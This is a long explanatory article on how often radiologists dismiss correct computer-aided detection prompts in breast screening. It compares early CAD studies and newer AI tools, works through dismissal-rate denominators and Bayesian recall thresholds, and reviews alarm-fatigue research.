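# Dismissal of correct computer-aided detection prompts in mammography and clinical practice

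## What a prompt is and what counts as dismissing a correct one

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that searches a medical image for possible signs of disease and marks them so that a clinician can look again. Each mark is called a prompt. Radiologists use CAD mainly in breast screening, where they read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from large numbers of women, fewer than 1% of whom have cancer. Regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, report that it was used on 5% of US digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012. Systems from before the rise of deep learning are called early CAD, and vendors sell their successors as AI. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US device regulator, defines all such systems as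 intended to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image. A clinician still has to look at each prompt and act on it.

Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, a study paid for by the maker of a newer CAD program, showed seven radiologists the old mammogram of a 63-year-old woman with a small cancer in a fatty breast, where there was little dense tissue to hide it. A different radiologist had first read the mammogram with an early CAD system available and let the cancer pass, and it was diagnosed 1,140 days later. Before seeing the newer program's output, one of the seven wanted to recall the woman for further tests. The program had drawn a box around the cancer and given it a score of 78 out of 100. After seeing this, four more radiologists wanted to recall her, but the remaining two still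 did not.

Those two radiologists dismissed a correct prompt in a test, where they did not have the woman's earlier mammograms for comparison and their answers did not affect her care. In a clinic, the same decision would have lost her the chance of a diagnosis three years earlier.

### From a score to a recall

The software first scores regions of the image. In Transpara, a widely studied AI product, each suspicious region gets a score from 1 to 100, and a region scoring 60 or above raises the score of the whole examination to 10, the top of a separate ten-point scale (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). A prompt marks a particular spot on the image. A flag marks the whole examination as suspicious, and it can come with a prompt in the right place, a prompt in the wrong place, or no prompt.

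The software shows its output to the radiologist only when the score is above a chosen threshold, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but also produces more false marks. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), a study of early CAD, used settings that detected about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications (specks of calcium that can accompany a tumour), with an average of 2.5 false marks across each woman's four films. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a far stricter setting in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, where the alert appeared on about 1.5% of examinations. A threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy,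 fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's AI system moved from stored mammograms to live trials at 12 sites, the images had changed enough that the threshold needed recalibration.

Some products also cap the number of marks. The version of Transpara studied at Johns Hopkins shows at most two marks per view (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*). An old surgical scar and a biopsy clip could use up both marks and leave a cancer unmarked.

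The timing of the marks matters because showing them only after a first reading leaves a record of what the radiologist would have done alone, which simultaneous display does not. With early CAD, radiologists generally read the images before opening the prompts. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009), in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, note that the FDA required this order for digital mammograms. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists see the AI output from the start of the reading. PRAIM used a variant of the older order, in which the radiologist first read the examination without the alert. If the radiologist judged it "unsuspicious" but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, a warning showed the location of the finding, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

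In the United States, a single radiologist usually decides whether to recall a patient. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge every mammogram. Under NHS Breast Screening Programme guidance, double reading is mandatory in England, services may hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and a third reader or a small panel arbitrates disputed cases. In Germany, if either reader finds a mammogram suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference.

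The first reader can accept a correct prompt that an arbitrator then dismisses. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, and 541 of those led to a recall. Arbitration rarely recovers a correct prompt that the readers dismissed, because it normally deals only with cases that a reader has raised. According to the NHS guidance, the arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". Lehnen and colleagues avoided this limit by treating the software as a reader in its own right, so that a top score sent the examination to the conference even when both radiologists had passed it as normal.

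### The right woman, the wrong spot

In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, one woman had a cancer in her left breast, but the software gave her examination the top score because of a finding in her right breast. This is a success at examination level, since the software flagged a woman who had cancer, but a miss at lesion level, where a prompt is correct only if it marks the cancer. Lehnen and colleagues counted it as a miss.

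Studies of mammography AI usually report results per examination, which overstates how often the software locates the cancer. Among 205 cancers at Johns Hopkins, Ambinder and colleagues found that 188 were in examinations with an intermediate or elevated score, but the software had marked the cancer itself in only 175. In the other 13, it flagged the examination without marking the tumour.

Early CAD placed more prompts, so counting all women with a prompt, rather than only those with a prompt on the cancer, changed how often readers appeared to dismiss correct prompts. Gilbert and colleagues had radiologists re-read films from 1996, including those of 312 women whose cancer was found then or later. The software placed at least one prompt on the films of 204 of these women, and the readers did not recall 86 of them (42%). For 64 of the 86, every prompt was somewhere other than the cancer.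 A radiologist who dismisses a prompt on harmless tissue has judged that prompt correctly, even if there is a tumour elsewhere in the breast. Of the 119 cancers with a prompt in the right place, the readers failed to recall 22, or 18%.

Location does not quite settle whether a prompt was correct either. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location*, examined 120 interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due) from the Norwegian programme, all with the top AI score. The AI mark matched the site of the later tumour in 93 cases, but on both views of the breast in only 26. Four radiologists then reviewed the screening images, knowing the diagnosis, and classed 37 of the 93 as true negatives, the category for images without an abnormal finding.

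Judged by position alone, a mark on such an image was a correct prompt. Gilbert and colleagues set a stricter rule, which required the prompt to fall inside the outline of the cancer and the old film to show at least minimal signs of it. The stricter rule seems fairer for judging readers, because counting by position alone means blaming them for ignoring marks they could hardly have justified acting on at the time.

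### Missed, unseen and dismissed

When a screening programme that uses detection software misses a cancer, the radiologist often had no correct prompt to dismiss. Ambinder and colleagues traced 18 interval cancers among women whose mammograms a radiologist had read with the AI output on display. The software missed 15 of these cancers, scoring 8 of the examinations as low risk and marking a different part of the breast in the other 7. Dismissal can explain only the remaining 3, where the software marked the tumour but the woman was not recalled. Even in these cases, the records establish only that the mark was visible, and concluding that the radiologist looked at it and decided against it requires a small further inference.

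Sometimes the software marks a cancer but no reader sees the mark. Koch and colleagues took the Norwegian marks from software run years after the screening, so no reader could have accepted or dismissed them. In PRAIM, the software also analysed the control group's images, and 3,140 control examinations crossed the alert threshold without their readers seeing an alert.

Many estimates of what AI could achieve are based on unseen marks, and so assume that no correct mark would be dismissed. In the Norwegian data, 40% of interval cancers had the top score and 78% of those had a mark in the right place, so in theory the software could prevent about 30% of interval cancers. Koch and colleagues note that this figure assumes every such woman would be recalled and diagnosed, and they doubt that many of the subtler findings would lead to a recall in practice. Ambinder and colleagues make the same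 objection to retrospective studies in general, citing their three marks that were displayed but not heeded.

### Two dismissal rates

Suppose the software places a correct prompt on 100 cancers. The radiologists had already reported 80 of them without its help, and they stand by those reports. The other 20 are unaided misses, cancers that the radiologists had not reported before they saw the software's output. Because of the prompts, they recall the women with 6 of these cancers, but they dismiss the prompts on the other 14.

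The same decisions by the same readers give a rate of 14% if one divides the 14 by all correct prompts, and 70% if one divides by only the 20 correct prompts on unaided misses.

The first figure also depends heavily on the choice of cases. In the right-hand column below, the same readers have a harder set of cases and find only 40 cancers without prompts, but their response to prompts on missed cancers is unchanged.

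| Invented example | Mixed cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct prompt | 100 | 100 |
| Reported before the prompt appeared | 80 | 40 |
| Unaided misses | 20 | 60 |
| Correct prompts dismissed | 14 | 42 |
| Dismissed, as a share of all correct prompts | 14% | 42% |
| Dismissed, as a share of correct prompts on unaided misses | 70% | 70% |

As long as nobody withdraws a recall after seeing the prompts, the relation is simple:

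dismissed ÷ all correct prompts = (dismissed ÷ correct prompts on unaided misses) × (share of correct prompts that fall on unaided misses)

The overall rate measures how often the final decision disagrees with a correct mark, so it is low whenever readers find most of the marked cancers by themselves. The rate on unaided misses is closer to what a patient would care about, because a prompt can add a detection only when the reader missed the cancer unaided. In the mixed set, the software could have added 20 detections and added 6.

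Published figures differ in this way. The 18% from Gilbert and colleagues is an overall rate, whereas the 71% in *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), which tested eight radiologists on cancers that clinics had overlooked, refers to missed cancers. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

The dismissal rate for unaided misses also requires a record of the radiologist's unaided decision, which does not exist when the marks are on screen from the start. At Johns Hopkins, 3 of 175 correctly marked cancers, under 2%, did not lead to a recall. How many of the other 172 the radiologists would have found without help is unknown, so the data cannot show whether those three dismissals were a small or a large share of the cancers the software could have helped them find.

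### How the truth comes out

All of these counts require knowing where the cancers were. Doctors usually find out quickly whether a recalled woman has cancer, because she has further imaging and, if that looks suspicious, a biopsy. In the German programme, women without cancer typically complete their examinations within two weeks, so a radiologist who accepts a false prompt can learn of the error within the month.

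A radiologist who dismisses a prompt usually doesn't learn at the time whether it was correct. If the woman isn't recalled, she has no biopsy and returns to routine screening, which is every two years in Germany and Norway and every three in England. If the prompt was correct, the cancer may be found before the next screen, as an interval cancer, or at that screen, as a next-round cancer. Of the 18 interval cancers at Johns Hopkins, 8 were found as a lump, 9 on additional MRI scans of high-risk women and 1 by chance on a chest scan, at a median of 239 days after the screen. Gilbert and colleagues could judge prompts on the 1996 films because they had the women's later history. Of their 315 cancers, 49 had appeared between screens, 96 at the 1999 screen and 85 after that.

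The length of follow-up therefore affects the count. Ambinder and colleagues looked for cancers within one year, so their three would not include a correct prompt on a tumour that emerged after 18 months.

A reviewer also has to re-examine the earlier images. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* provides for such reviews, partly because readers learn from them. In the Dutch study *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, two radiologists independently checked whether cancers found at later rounds had been visible at the previous screen and should have led to a recall then. To identify a dismissed prompt, a reviewer must also have the marks the software made at the time and compare their position with the tumour's.

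Finding out whether a dismissed prompt was correct can take years. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156 of them. Eisemann and colleagues could not say whether those rejections spared women needless tests or missed cancers, and they left the question to a follow-up of two to three years.

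## How often readers of early CAD dismissed correct prompts

Most researchers who studied early CAD avoided the wait for outcomes by having radiologists re-read old mammograms from women whose later history was already known. CADET II, a British trial, instead tested CAD in live screening. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2012 and used software that vendors have long since replaced. Their dismissal rates range from 9% to 71%, mostly because the researchers used different denominators.

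### Prompts on cancers the readers had missed

Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago led the most direct measurement, *Clinically missed cancer*. His team assembled 300 film examinations, including 234 in which the original radiologists had found nothing and the women stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The other 66 women had 69 cancers that the original radiologists had missed; three of the women had two each. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, a trade-press summary of the paper, at least one of two radiologists looking back at the old films could see each missed cancer.

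Eight radiologists read the whole set. They rated each examination on BI-RADS, the standard American scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, marked the location of anything suspicious, and recorded how confident they were that the woman needed further tests. They then opened the prompts and rated the examination again. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a report on Nishikawa's first presentation of the results in 2006, describes the software as state of the art for 2003. The software placed about two false marks on each case, roughly 600 in total.

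The average reader found 55% of the cancers without the prompts and 61% with them, a gain of 3.75 cancers. The average reader also dismissed correct prompts on another 9.25 cancers they had missed without the prompts, which was 71% of the 13 prompts that could have added a detection. Together, the eight readers dismissed 74 of these prompts and accepted 30.

According to the conclusion, which carries a correction, the 71% figure applies only to missed cancers. The abstract's statement that radiologists ignored "71% of correct computer prompts" is easy to misread as referring to all correct prompts.

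Without prompts, the average reader found 55% of the 69 cancers and missed about 31. The software correctly marked only 13 of those, so the remaining misses could not have come from dismissing correct prompts. If readers had accepted every correct prompt, they would have found about 74% of the cancers, rather than the 61% they found with the software. Their improvement came with some additional false alarms, as the average number of women recalled rose from 76 to 86. A combined score of how well readers located cancers and separated them from harmless findings rose from 0.641 to 0.659, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The prompts may therefore have made readers somewhat more willing to recall women without making them much better at judging what they saw.

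An Italian study from nine years earlier allows the same calculation. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, took 31 mammograms that radiologists in the Florence screening programme had passed as negative, all from women who developed cancer within the next two years. A reviewer who had not seen the later diagnostic images could see enough of the cancer on 11 of them to warrant further tests. The other 20 had only minimal signs. Ciatto and colleagues mixed these with 89 mammograms from women who stayed healthy, and 19 radiologists read all 120 without the software. One to two weeks later they read the set again with paper printouts of the software's marks. The software made 340 marks, or 2.8 per case, and 73 of the 89 healthy women had at least one.

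Ciatto and colleagues did not publish a dismissal rate, but one can work it out from their counts:

- The software marked 15 of the cancers. (They give 16 in one place, but their other counts fit 15.) With 19 readers, that makes 285 readings of a correctly marked cancer.
- Without the prompts, readers found the cancer in 190 of all their readings. Of these, 77 were readings of unmarked cancers, which leaves 113 of marked ones.
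- Readers had therefore missed a marked cancer 172 times.
- With the prompts, they picked up 58 of the 172 and dismissed the other 114.

The dismissals come to 66% of the correct prompts on unaided misses, and 40% of all correct prompts.

Readers changed their decision about one time in three when a prompt marked a cancer they had missed, but only about one time in ten when it marked a healthy woman they had first passed, so they were not responding at random. Still, some of the 58 gains probably came from readers' ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions. On the unmarked cancers, readers had suspected cancer in 77 readings the first time and only 31 the second. Ciatto and colleagues disregarded such reversals because CAD was supposed only to add recalls, not cancel them. If readers also changed their minds about some marked cancers, the final number passed over was higher than 114.

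In the Florence study, readers dismissed between 69% and 75% of the prompts on clearly visible cancers they had missed, compared with 53% to 63% for minimal signs. These are ranges because the number of readers who found the one clearly visible cancer without a mark is unknown. I would not rely on the gap itself, because readers using the prompts recalled 24% of the healthy women, and Ciatto and colleagues note that recalling 20–25% of cases at random would have caught nearly as many of the minimal-sign cancers. But the figures make it hard to attribute the whole 66% to cancers that nobody could have been expected to act on.

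### Prompts on all the marked cancers

The other early studies report only the share of all correct prompts that readers dismissed, and these rates are much lower.

The 18% that Gilbert and colleagues found (22 of 119 cancers) came from eight readers, four from each of two British screening centres, who each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. Before the study they trained with the software for two months, on practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to dismissing prompts where cancer is rare. The study set had 315 cancers among 10,096 examinations, which was closer to real screening than the Chicago or Florence sets, but nobody acted on the readers' recommendations.

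The readers recorded what they saw before they opened the prompts, but the published results give only their final decisions. Screening in 1996 had found 80 of the 119 cancers without any software, and the other 39 came to light later. This suggests that many of the prompts were redundant.

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, ran two experiments for the British health service with an earlier version of the same product, R2 ImageChecker. Radiologists, breast clinicians and specially trained radiographers read each set of films twice, once with a printed sheet of prompts and once without, in random order. The larger experiment had 50 readers and 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. The smaller one had 35 readers and 120 cases, 44 of them cancers. Taylor and colleagues deliberately made the smaller experiment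 favourable to CAD by using only cancers that a film reader had previously missed and favouring those that the software had marked.

Even so, sensitivity in the smaller experiment rose only from 78% to 81%, which was not statistically significant. According to Gilbert and colleagues, readers in this experiment recalled 78% of correctly prompted cancers, which implies that they dismissed 22%. Their figure should be treated with some caution because it is lower than the 81% of all 44 cancers that readers recalled with the prompts, and the two counts may not cover quite the same readings.

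CADET II is the only study of the group in which a dismissal could affect a patient. It compared one reader using CAD to conventional double reading, and each woman's mammogram was read both ways. *Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-aided Detection* (James, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) reports 227 cancers among 28,204 women. Both methods led to a recall for 170 of the cancers, and only one did for the other 57. Because the double readers might recall a woman whom the reader with CAD had passed, the researchers could quickly learn that a dismissed prompt had been correct.

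Fiona Gilbert later presented an analysis of how readers responded to the prompts, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. Of 201 cancers with known prompt data, the reader using CAD recalled 160 and missed 41. The software had correctly marked 16 of the missed cancers. Gilbert's figures for three types of lesion include 15 of these 16 dismissals among 172 correctly marked cancers, a rate of about 9%.

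This 9% is probably too low, because the trial counted only cancers that at least one of the two arrangements detected. If the reader with CAD dismissed a correct prompt and the double readers also did not recall the woman, her cancer would have emerged only later and would be missing from both the 15 and the 172.

### Which correct prompts readers dismissed

A screening mammogram normally shows each breast from two angles, and early CAD analysed each view separately. In the Chicago study, readers were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt when the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Nishikawa said this was because these cancers tend to be subtle, while a cancer marked in both views is usually easier to recognise once the prompt points to it. At the same meeting, Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester,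 New York, reported that CAD had marked 65% of masses in only one view.

The software used by Gilbert and colleagues drew larger prompts for findings it scored higher, and readers dismissed large mass prompts on cancers less often than small ones. They failed to recall 7 of 24 cancers with a small mass prompt (29%) and 3 of 52 with a large one (6%). There was no such trend for calcifications, where readers failed to recall 3 of 14 cancers with a small prompt and 6 of 19 with a large one.

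The study could not show that readers trusted the larger symbols more, because a mass with a high score probably also looked more like cancer to the radiologist, with or without a prompt. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two explanations would require showing the same films again with prompts of a single size. They did find almost no correlation between the size of the prompt and the size of the tumour (0.10), so readers were not just responding to bigger tumours. They suggest that readers may have recalled calcifications whatever the size of the prompt, because harmless and malignant specks look so alike that a biopsy seems safer.

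CADET II did not reproduce the effect. The size and number of marks, breast density, and lesion size made no difference to whether readers ignored a correct mark. Readers ignored correct marks more often when the cancer was hard to see. They did so for 12 of 31 subtle lesions, but for only 4 of the more obvious cancers.

The type of lesion may have mattered too:

| CADET II | Correctly marked | Ignored | Share ignored |
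|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 117 | 6 | 5% |
| Calcifications | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| Parenchymal distortions | 7 | 4 | 57% |

A parenchymal distortion is a place where breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, often without a visible lump. Four out of seven is too small a sample to give a reliable rate. But the software also did poorly on distortions, correctly marking only half of the cancers that took this form, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, a news report on the paper by James and colleagues. Given so few cases and no clear pattern in the rest, Gilbert told the meeting that readers seemed "to behave inconsistently in a small proportion of cases".

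The less experienced radiologists in the Chicago study relied on CAD more, gained more from it and ignored fewer correct prompts. Destounis described the same pattern in clinical practice in AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity* (2009), saying that novices believed the marks, whereas experts had made up their minds before they turned the prompts on.

### Did readers ignore the prompts?

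In the larger experiment by Taylor and colleagues, readers detected about 78% of the cancers with or without CAD. The simplest explanation would be that they ignored it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, tested this using the paper forms on which the readers had drawn the position of each finding. They transcribed 2,889 reports on 59 of the 60 cancers. All 50 readers had recalled 14 of these cancers both with and without the prompts, so the analysis focused on the other 45. An expert had identified 82 separate signs of cancer on those films, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

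When readers could see the prompts, they rated the marked signs as suspicious about 2 percentage points more often, and signs without a correct prompt nearly 4 points less often, than when they could not. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so CAD appeared to have no effect overall. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that "Mammogram readers do not ignore prompts".

This contradicts the wording of the Chicago study more than its findings. If a radiologist considers a prompt and decides that the tissue is harmless, Nishikawa and colleagues would count the prompt as ignored, while Alberdi and colleagues would say that the reader had reacted to it. A gain of 2 points is also quite small, though it cannot be converted into a dismissal rate without knowing how many of the marked signs each reader had missed unaided.

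The effect of correct prompts varied widely between readers. Alberdi and colleagues estimated that a correct prompt made the less accurate readers, who were the majority, up to 10% less likely to miss a moderately difficult sign. The prompts seemed to make the most accurate 10–20% of readers more likely to miss such signs. This fits the Chicago finding on experience, although accuracy and experience differ. Alberdi and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

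The forms also showed that 196 (13.5%) of the 1,450 recalls readers made with the prompts on view were for something other than the cancer. Gilbert and colleagues based their 18% on whether readers recalled the woman, so their 97 successes may include women recalled for a harmless spot after readers dismissed the correct prompt.

### Why the rates run from 9% to 71%

The table sets the studies side by side. The two Florence rates and the Chicago minimum come from calculations on the published counts.

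| Study | Cancers in the set | Cancer cases as a share of the set | Decisions affected patients | Dismissed, of all correct prompts | Dismissed, of correct prompts on unaided misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinically missed cancer* | 69, all missed in the clinic | 22% | No | At least 18% | 71% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 31, all interval cancers | 26% | No | 40% | 66% |
| Taylor and colleagues, smaller experiment | 44, all previously missed | 37% | No | 22% | Unknown |
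| Gilbert and colleagues | 315, of which screening had found 85 | 3% | No | 18% | Unknown |
| CADET II | 201, detected in the trial | 0.8% | Yes | About 9% | Unknown |

The Chicago minimum assumes that the software marked all 38 cancers that the average reader found unaided. Adding the 13 correct prompts on missed cancers gives 51 correct prompts, of which the reader dismissed 9.25, or 18%. If the software marked fewer of the 38, the rate would be higher. So the Chicago study, which had the most alarming figure, could have had an overall dismissal rate as low as that of Gilbert and colleagues.

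The CADET II readers could also have dismissed 71% of the correct prompts on cancers they had missed. With 16 dismissals, that would mean prompts led them to recall six or seven cancers they had missed, which is plausible in a trial where the reader with CAD recalled 160. For Gilbert and colleagues, the same percentage would mean that nine of the 97 recalls resulted from a prompt. Neither study reports how many recalls of cancers resulted from prompts, so their low rates are no evidence that their readers were more receptive to prompts than the readers in Chicago.

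Nishikawa also wanted to judge CAD by the cancers that radiologists had missed, according to AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies*. Only two early measurements do this, and their results of 71% and 66% are close considering that they come from different countries, products and readers.

The choice of cancers still affects that measure. Two radiologists had missed each cancer counted in the 71%, one in the clinic and one in the test, and the same is true of the Florence cancers. Cancers missed twice are likely to be harder to recognise than those a radiologist overlooks once through tiredness or distraction, which a prompt might easily help the radiologist catch. Both figures would then be too high as estimates for ordinary practice. Povyakalo, a co-author of the reanalysis of the British forms, later warned in general terms that the measured effects of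 CAD may be an artefact of how researchers put together their sets of cases.

Test conditions probably made readers less likely to dismiss correct prompts, because radiologists who know that a set contains many cancers tend to recall more freely. The Florence readers recalled 17% of the healthy women before they saw any prompts, whereas the reader using CAD in CADET II recalled 3.9% of all women, according to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*. The artificial setting is therefore unlikely to explain the high dismissal rates. Test readers also had far more chances to see CAD help. Nishikawa and colleagues estimated that a radiologist in practice who recognised a third of the correct prompts might read several thousand mammograms before finding CAD helpful.

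None of these studies measured the dismissal rate on unaided misses in live screening, so it is unknown whether these two biases cancel out. Destounis came closest by reviewing 60 cancers from her own clinic, where two radiologists read each mammogram and both had CAD. All 60 were visible in hindsight on an earlier mammogram. The software had marked 24 of them on the most recent earlier mammogram, but the radiologists had not acted on those prompts. The review cannot give a dismissal rate because it included only cancers the radiologists had missed, so by definition they had not acted on any correct prompts for them.

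In Rochester, 24 of the 60 cancers missed by readers using CAD (40%) had a correct prompt. The share is about half without the 13 women whose earlier CAD files were unavailable. The same calculation gives 39% for CADET II (16 of 41), about 34% for Chicago and 33% for Florence. It gives only 12% for the 1996 films, but many of the cancers in that set were found three or more years after the films were taken, so the films may have shown little or nothing for the software or the reader to find.

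## How false marks and frequent prompts lower the response to correct ones

In ordinary screening, a radiologist using early CAD saw several hundred false marks for every correct one, mostly because so few of the women had cancer. A worked example of this ratio uses illustrative cancer numbers, but its rate of 2.5 false marks per examination comes from the study by Gilbert and colleagues.

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 8 of them have cancer. The software puts one prompt on each of 7 cancers and misses the eighth. It also makes 2,500 false marks, so the radiologist sees 2,507 prompts. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of prompts that are correct, is about 0.3%, or 1 in 358.

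Most correct prompts also mark cancers the radiologist has already noticed. If the radiologist had reported 6 of the 7 marked cancers before looking at the prompts, only about one prompt in 2,500 could add a detection.

Some newer software makes far fewer false marks. One AI system in 2026 made 0.12 per examination. At that rate, the same women would have 120 false marks and 7 correct ones, so about 1 prompt in 18 would be correct.

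| Illustrative figures for 1,000 women | Early CAD | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| False marks per examination | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| False marks in total | 2,500 | 120 |
| Correct prompts | 7 | 7 |
| Prompts for each correct one | 358 | 18 |
| Prompts for each one on a cancer the radiologist had missed | 2,507 | 127 |

Making early CAD better at finding cancer would hardly have raised the share of correct prompts. Even if it had marked all 8 cancers, only 1 prompt in 314 would have been correct. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about warning systems in general, whose positive predictive value (PPV) is often low even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

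The presence of a prompt somewhere on a woman's films is almost no help in judging whether she has cancer. In the British study of the 1996 films, 64% of all cases had at least one prompt, compared with 65% of the women with cancer. A prompt can therefore help only by directing the radiologist to a particular spot.

### When it makes sense to dismiss a prompt

A prompt is evidence that changes the odds of cancer at the marked spot. The rule for updating the odds is Bayes' theorem:

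posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds of cancer before and after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the evidence appears on cancers divided by the rate at which it appears on harmless spots.

Suppose every woman's mammogram has ten harmless spots that look at least slightly like a tumour. The 1,000 women then have 10,000 harmless spots and 8 cancers, so the prior odds that any one spot is cancer are 1 to 1,250. Early CAD marks 87.5% of the cancers and 25% of the harmless spots. Its likelihood ratio is 3.5, so the odds that a marked spot is cancer are 1 to 357. The AI system marks the same share of cancers but only 1.2% of the harmless spots. Its likelihood ratio is about 73, so the odds for a spot it marks are 1 to 17.

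The radiologist then looks at the marked spot. If its appearance is ten times as common in marked cancers as in harmless marked spots, the odds of cancer become 1 to 36 with early CAD and 1 to 1.7 with the AI system.

Whether those odds justify a recall depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Recalling a healthy woman puts her through needless tests and worry, while passing a woman with cancer delays her diagnosis. A recall is the better choice when

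odds of cancer > harm of a needless recall ÷ harm of a missed cancer

If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recalling a woman is odds of 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. The 50 is invented, but the threshold it gives is plausible. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) cites a large US study in which mammography had a positive predictive value of 4.1% before clinics began using CAD. That figure is an average over all recalled women, so it should be higher than the threshold, which applies to the least suspicious woman still worth recalling.

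By this standard, a radiologist who knew only that early CAD had marked a spot should dismiss the prompt, because odds of 1 to 357 are well below 1 to 50. The appearance of the tissue would have to raise the odds about sevenfold to justify a recall. A prompt from the AI system is enough to raise the odds above the threshold, so the radiologist should recall the woman unless the tissue looks harmless enough to cut the odds to about a third of their value.

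Prompts on spots that the radiologist had already passed over need stronger support from the image, because only one of the marked cancers is among them. If the radiologist had not reported any of the falsely marked spots either, the odds that such a prompt marks a cancer are 1 to 2,500 with early CAD and 1 to 120 with the AI system. To justify acting on the prompt, a second look would have to raise these odds 50-fold with early CAD and 2.4-fold with the AI system. So even with very few false marks, a radiologist who reads the images first needs to see something mildly suspicious at the spot before acting on the prompt.

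Dismissing a prompt can therefore be the right decision even if the spot turns out to be cancer. Suppose 1,000 marked spots each have a 1% chance of being cancer once the radiologist has examined them. With a threshold of 2%, the radiologist should dismiss all of them, and about ten will be cancers. Reviewers would later count about ten dismissed correct prompts, although each decision was reasonable on the evidence. A high dismissal rate for marks in general is not a sign of carelessness either, because nearly all marks are false. In an early clinic study by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of all marks.

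Dismissing a prompt is no longer justified once the prompt and the appearance of the tissue together raise the odds of cancer past the threshold for recall. A radiologist used to early CAD could make this mistake after switching to software with a twentieth of the false marks, by continuing to dismiss prompts at the old rate. A radiologist using early CAD could also make it by giving no weight to a prompt on a spot that already looked almost suspicious enough for recall. A likelihood ratio of 3.5 is small, but it should be enough to decide a borderline case.

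### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Radiologists don't do these calculations while reading images, and people often respond to unreliable warnings in ways that don't match them. Most of the evidence for this comes from laboratory studies of alarms like those in cockpits and control rooms. The idea of alert fatigue on hospital wards is based on the same work.

The best-known finding is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews the early experiments. In Getty and colleagues' experiment, people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

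A person who knows the PPV and can't check an alarm should respond either to every alarm or to none, depending on whether the PPV is above their threshold. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 10% of the students used this all-or-none strategy. About 90% responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching.

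People who match their response rate to the share of true alarms dismiss some true alarms for no good reason. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time and dismisses a quarter of the true alarms. If 25% are true, someone who matches dismisses three quarters of the true alarms.

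Manzey and colleagues then tested how being able to check alarms affects people's responses to them. Across four experiments with 256 participants, they set the PPV at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. When participants could not check the alarms and the PPV was 50% or lower, most of them left a significant number of alarms unanswered. When participants could look up the data behind an alarm, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small even when checking took more effort, though the workload from other tasks affected the result.

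Experiments that let participants check alarms are closer to mammography, because a radiologist can always check a prompt by looking at the image. But participants in those experiments could find out whether an alarm was true, whereas a radiologist often can't tell even after a closer look at the mammogram. The experiments' reassuring result may therefore not apply to subtle cancers.

Radiologists must have been responding at least partly to what they saw at each prompted spot, rather than simply matching their acceptance rate to the proportion of prompts that were correct. At a PPV of 1 in 358, matching alone would mean accepting fewer than 0.3% of correct prompts. In the Chicago test, at most about 8% of the prompts were correct, yet the average reader accepted 29% of the correct prompts on cancers they had missed.

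### Acting on a mark and trusting its absence

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting as an alarm directs when it sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action while it is silent. In mammography, compliance would mean recalling a woman because of a prompt, and reliance would mean being less suspicious of tissue without one. Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction, proposed that false alarms mainly weaken compliance and missed events mainly weaken reliance.

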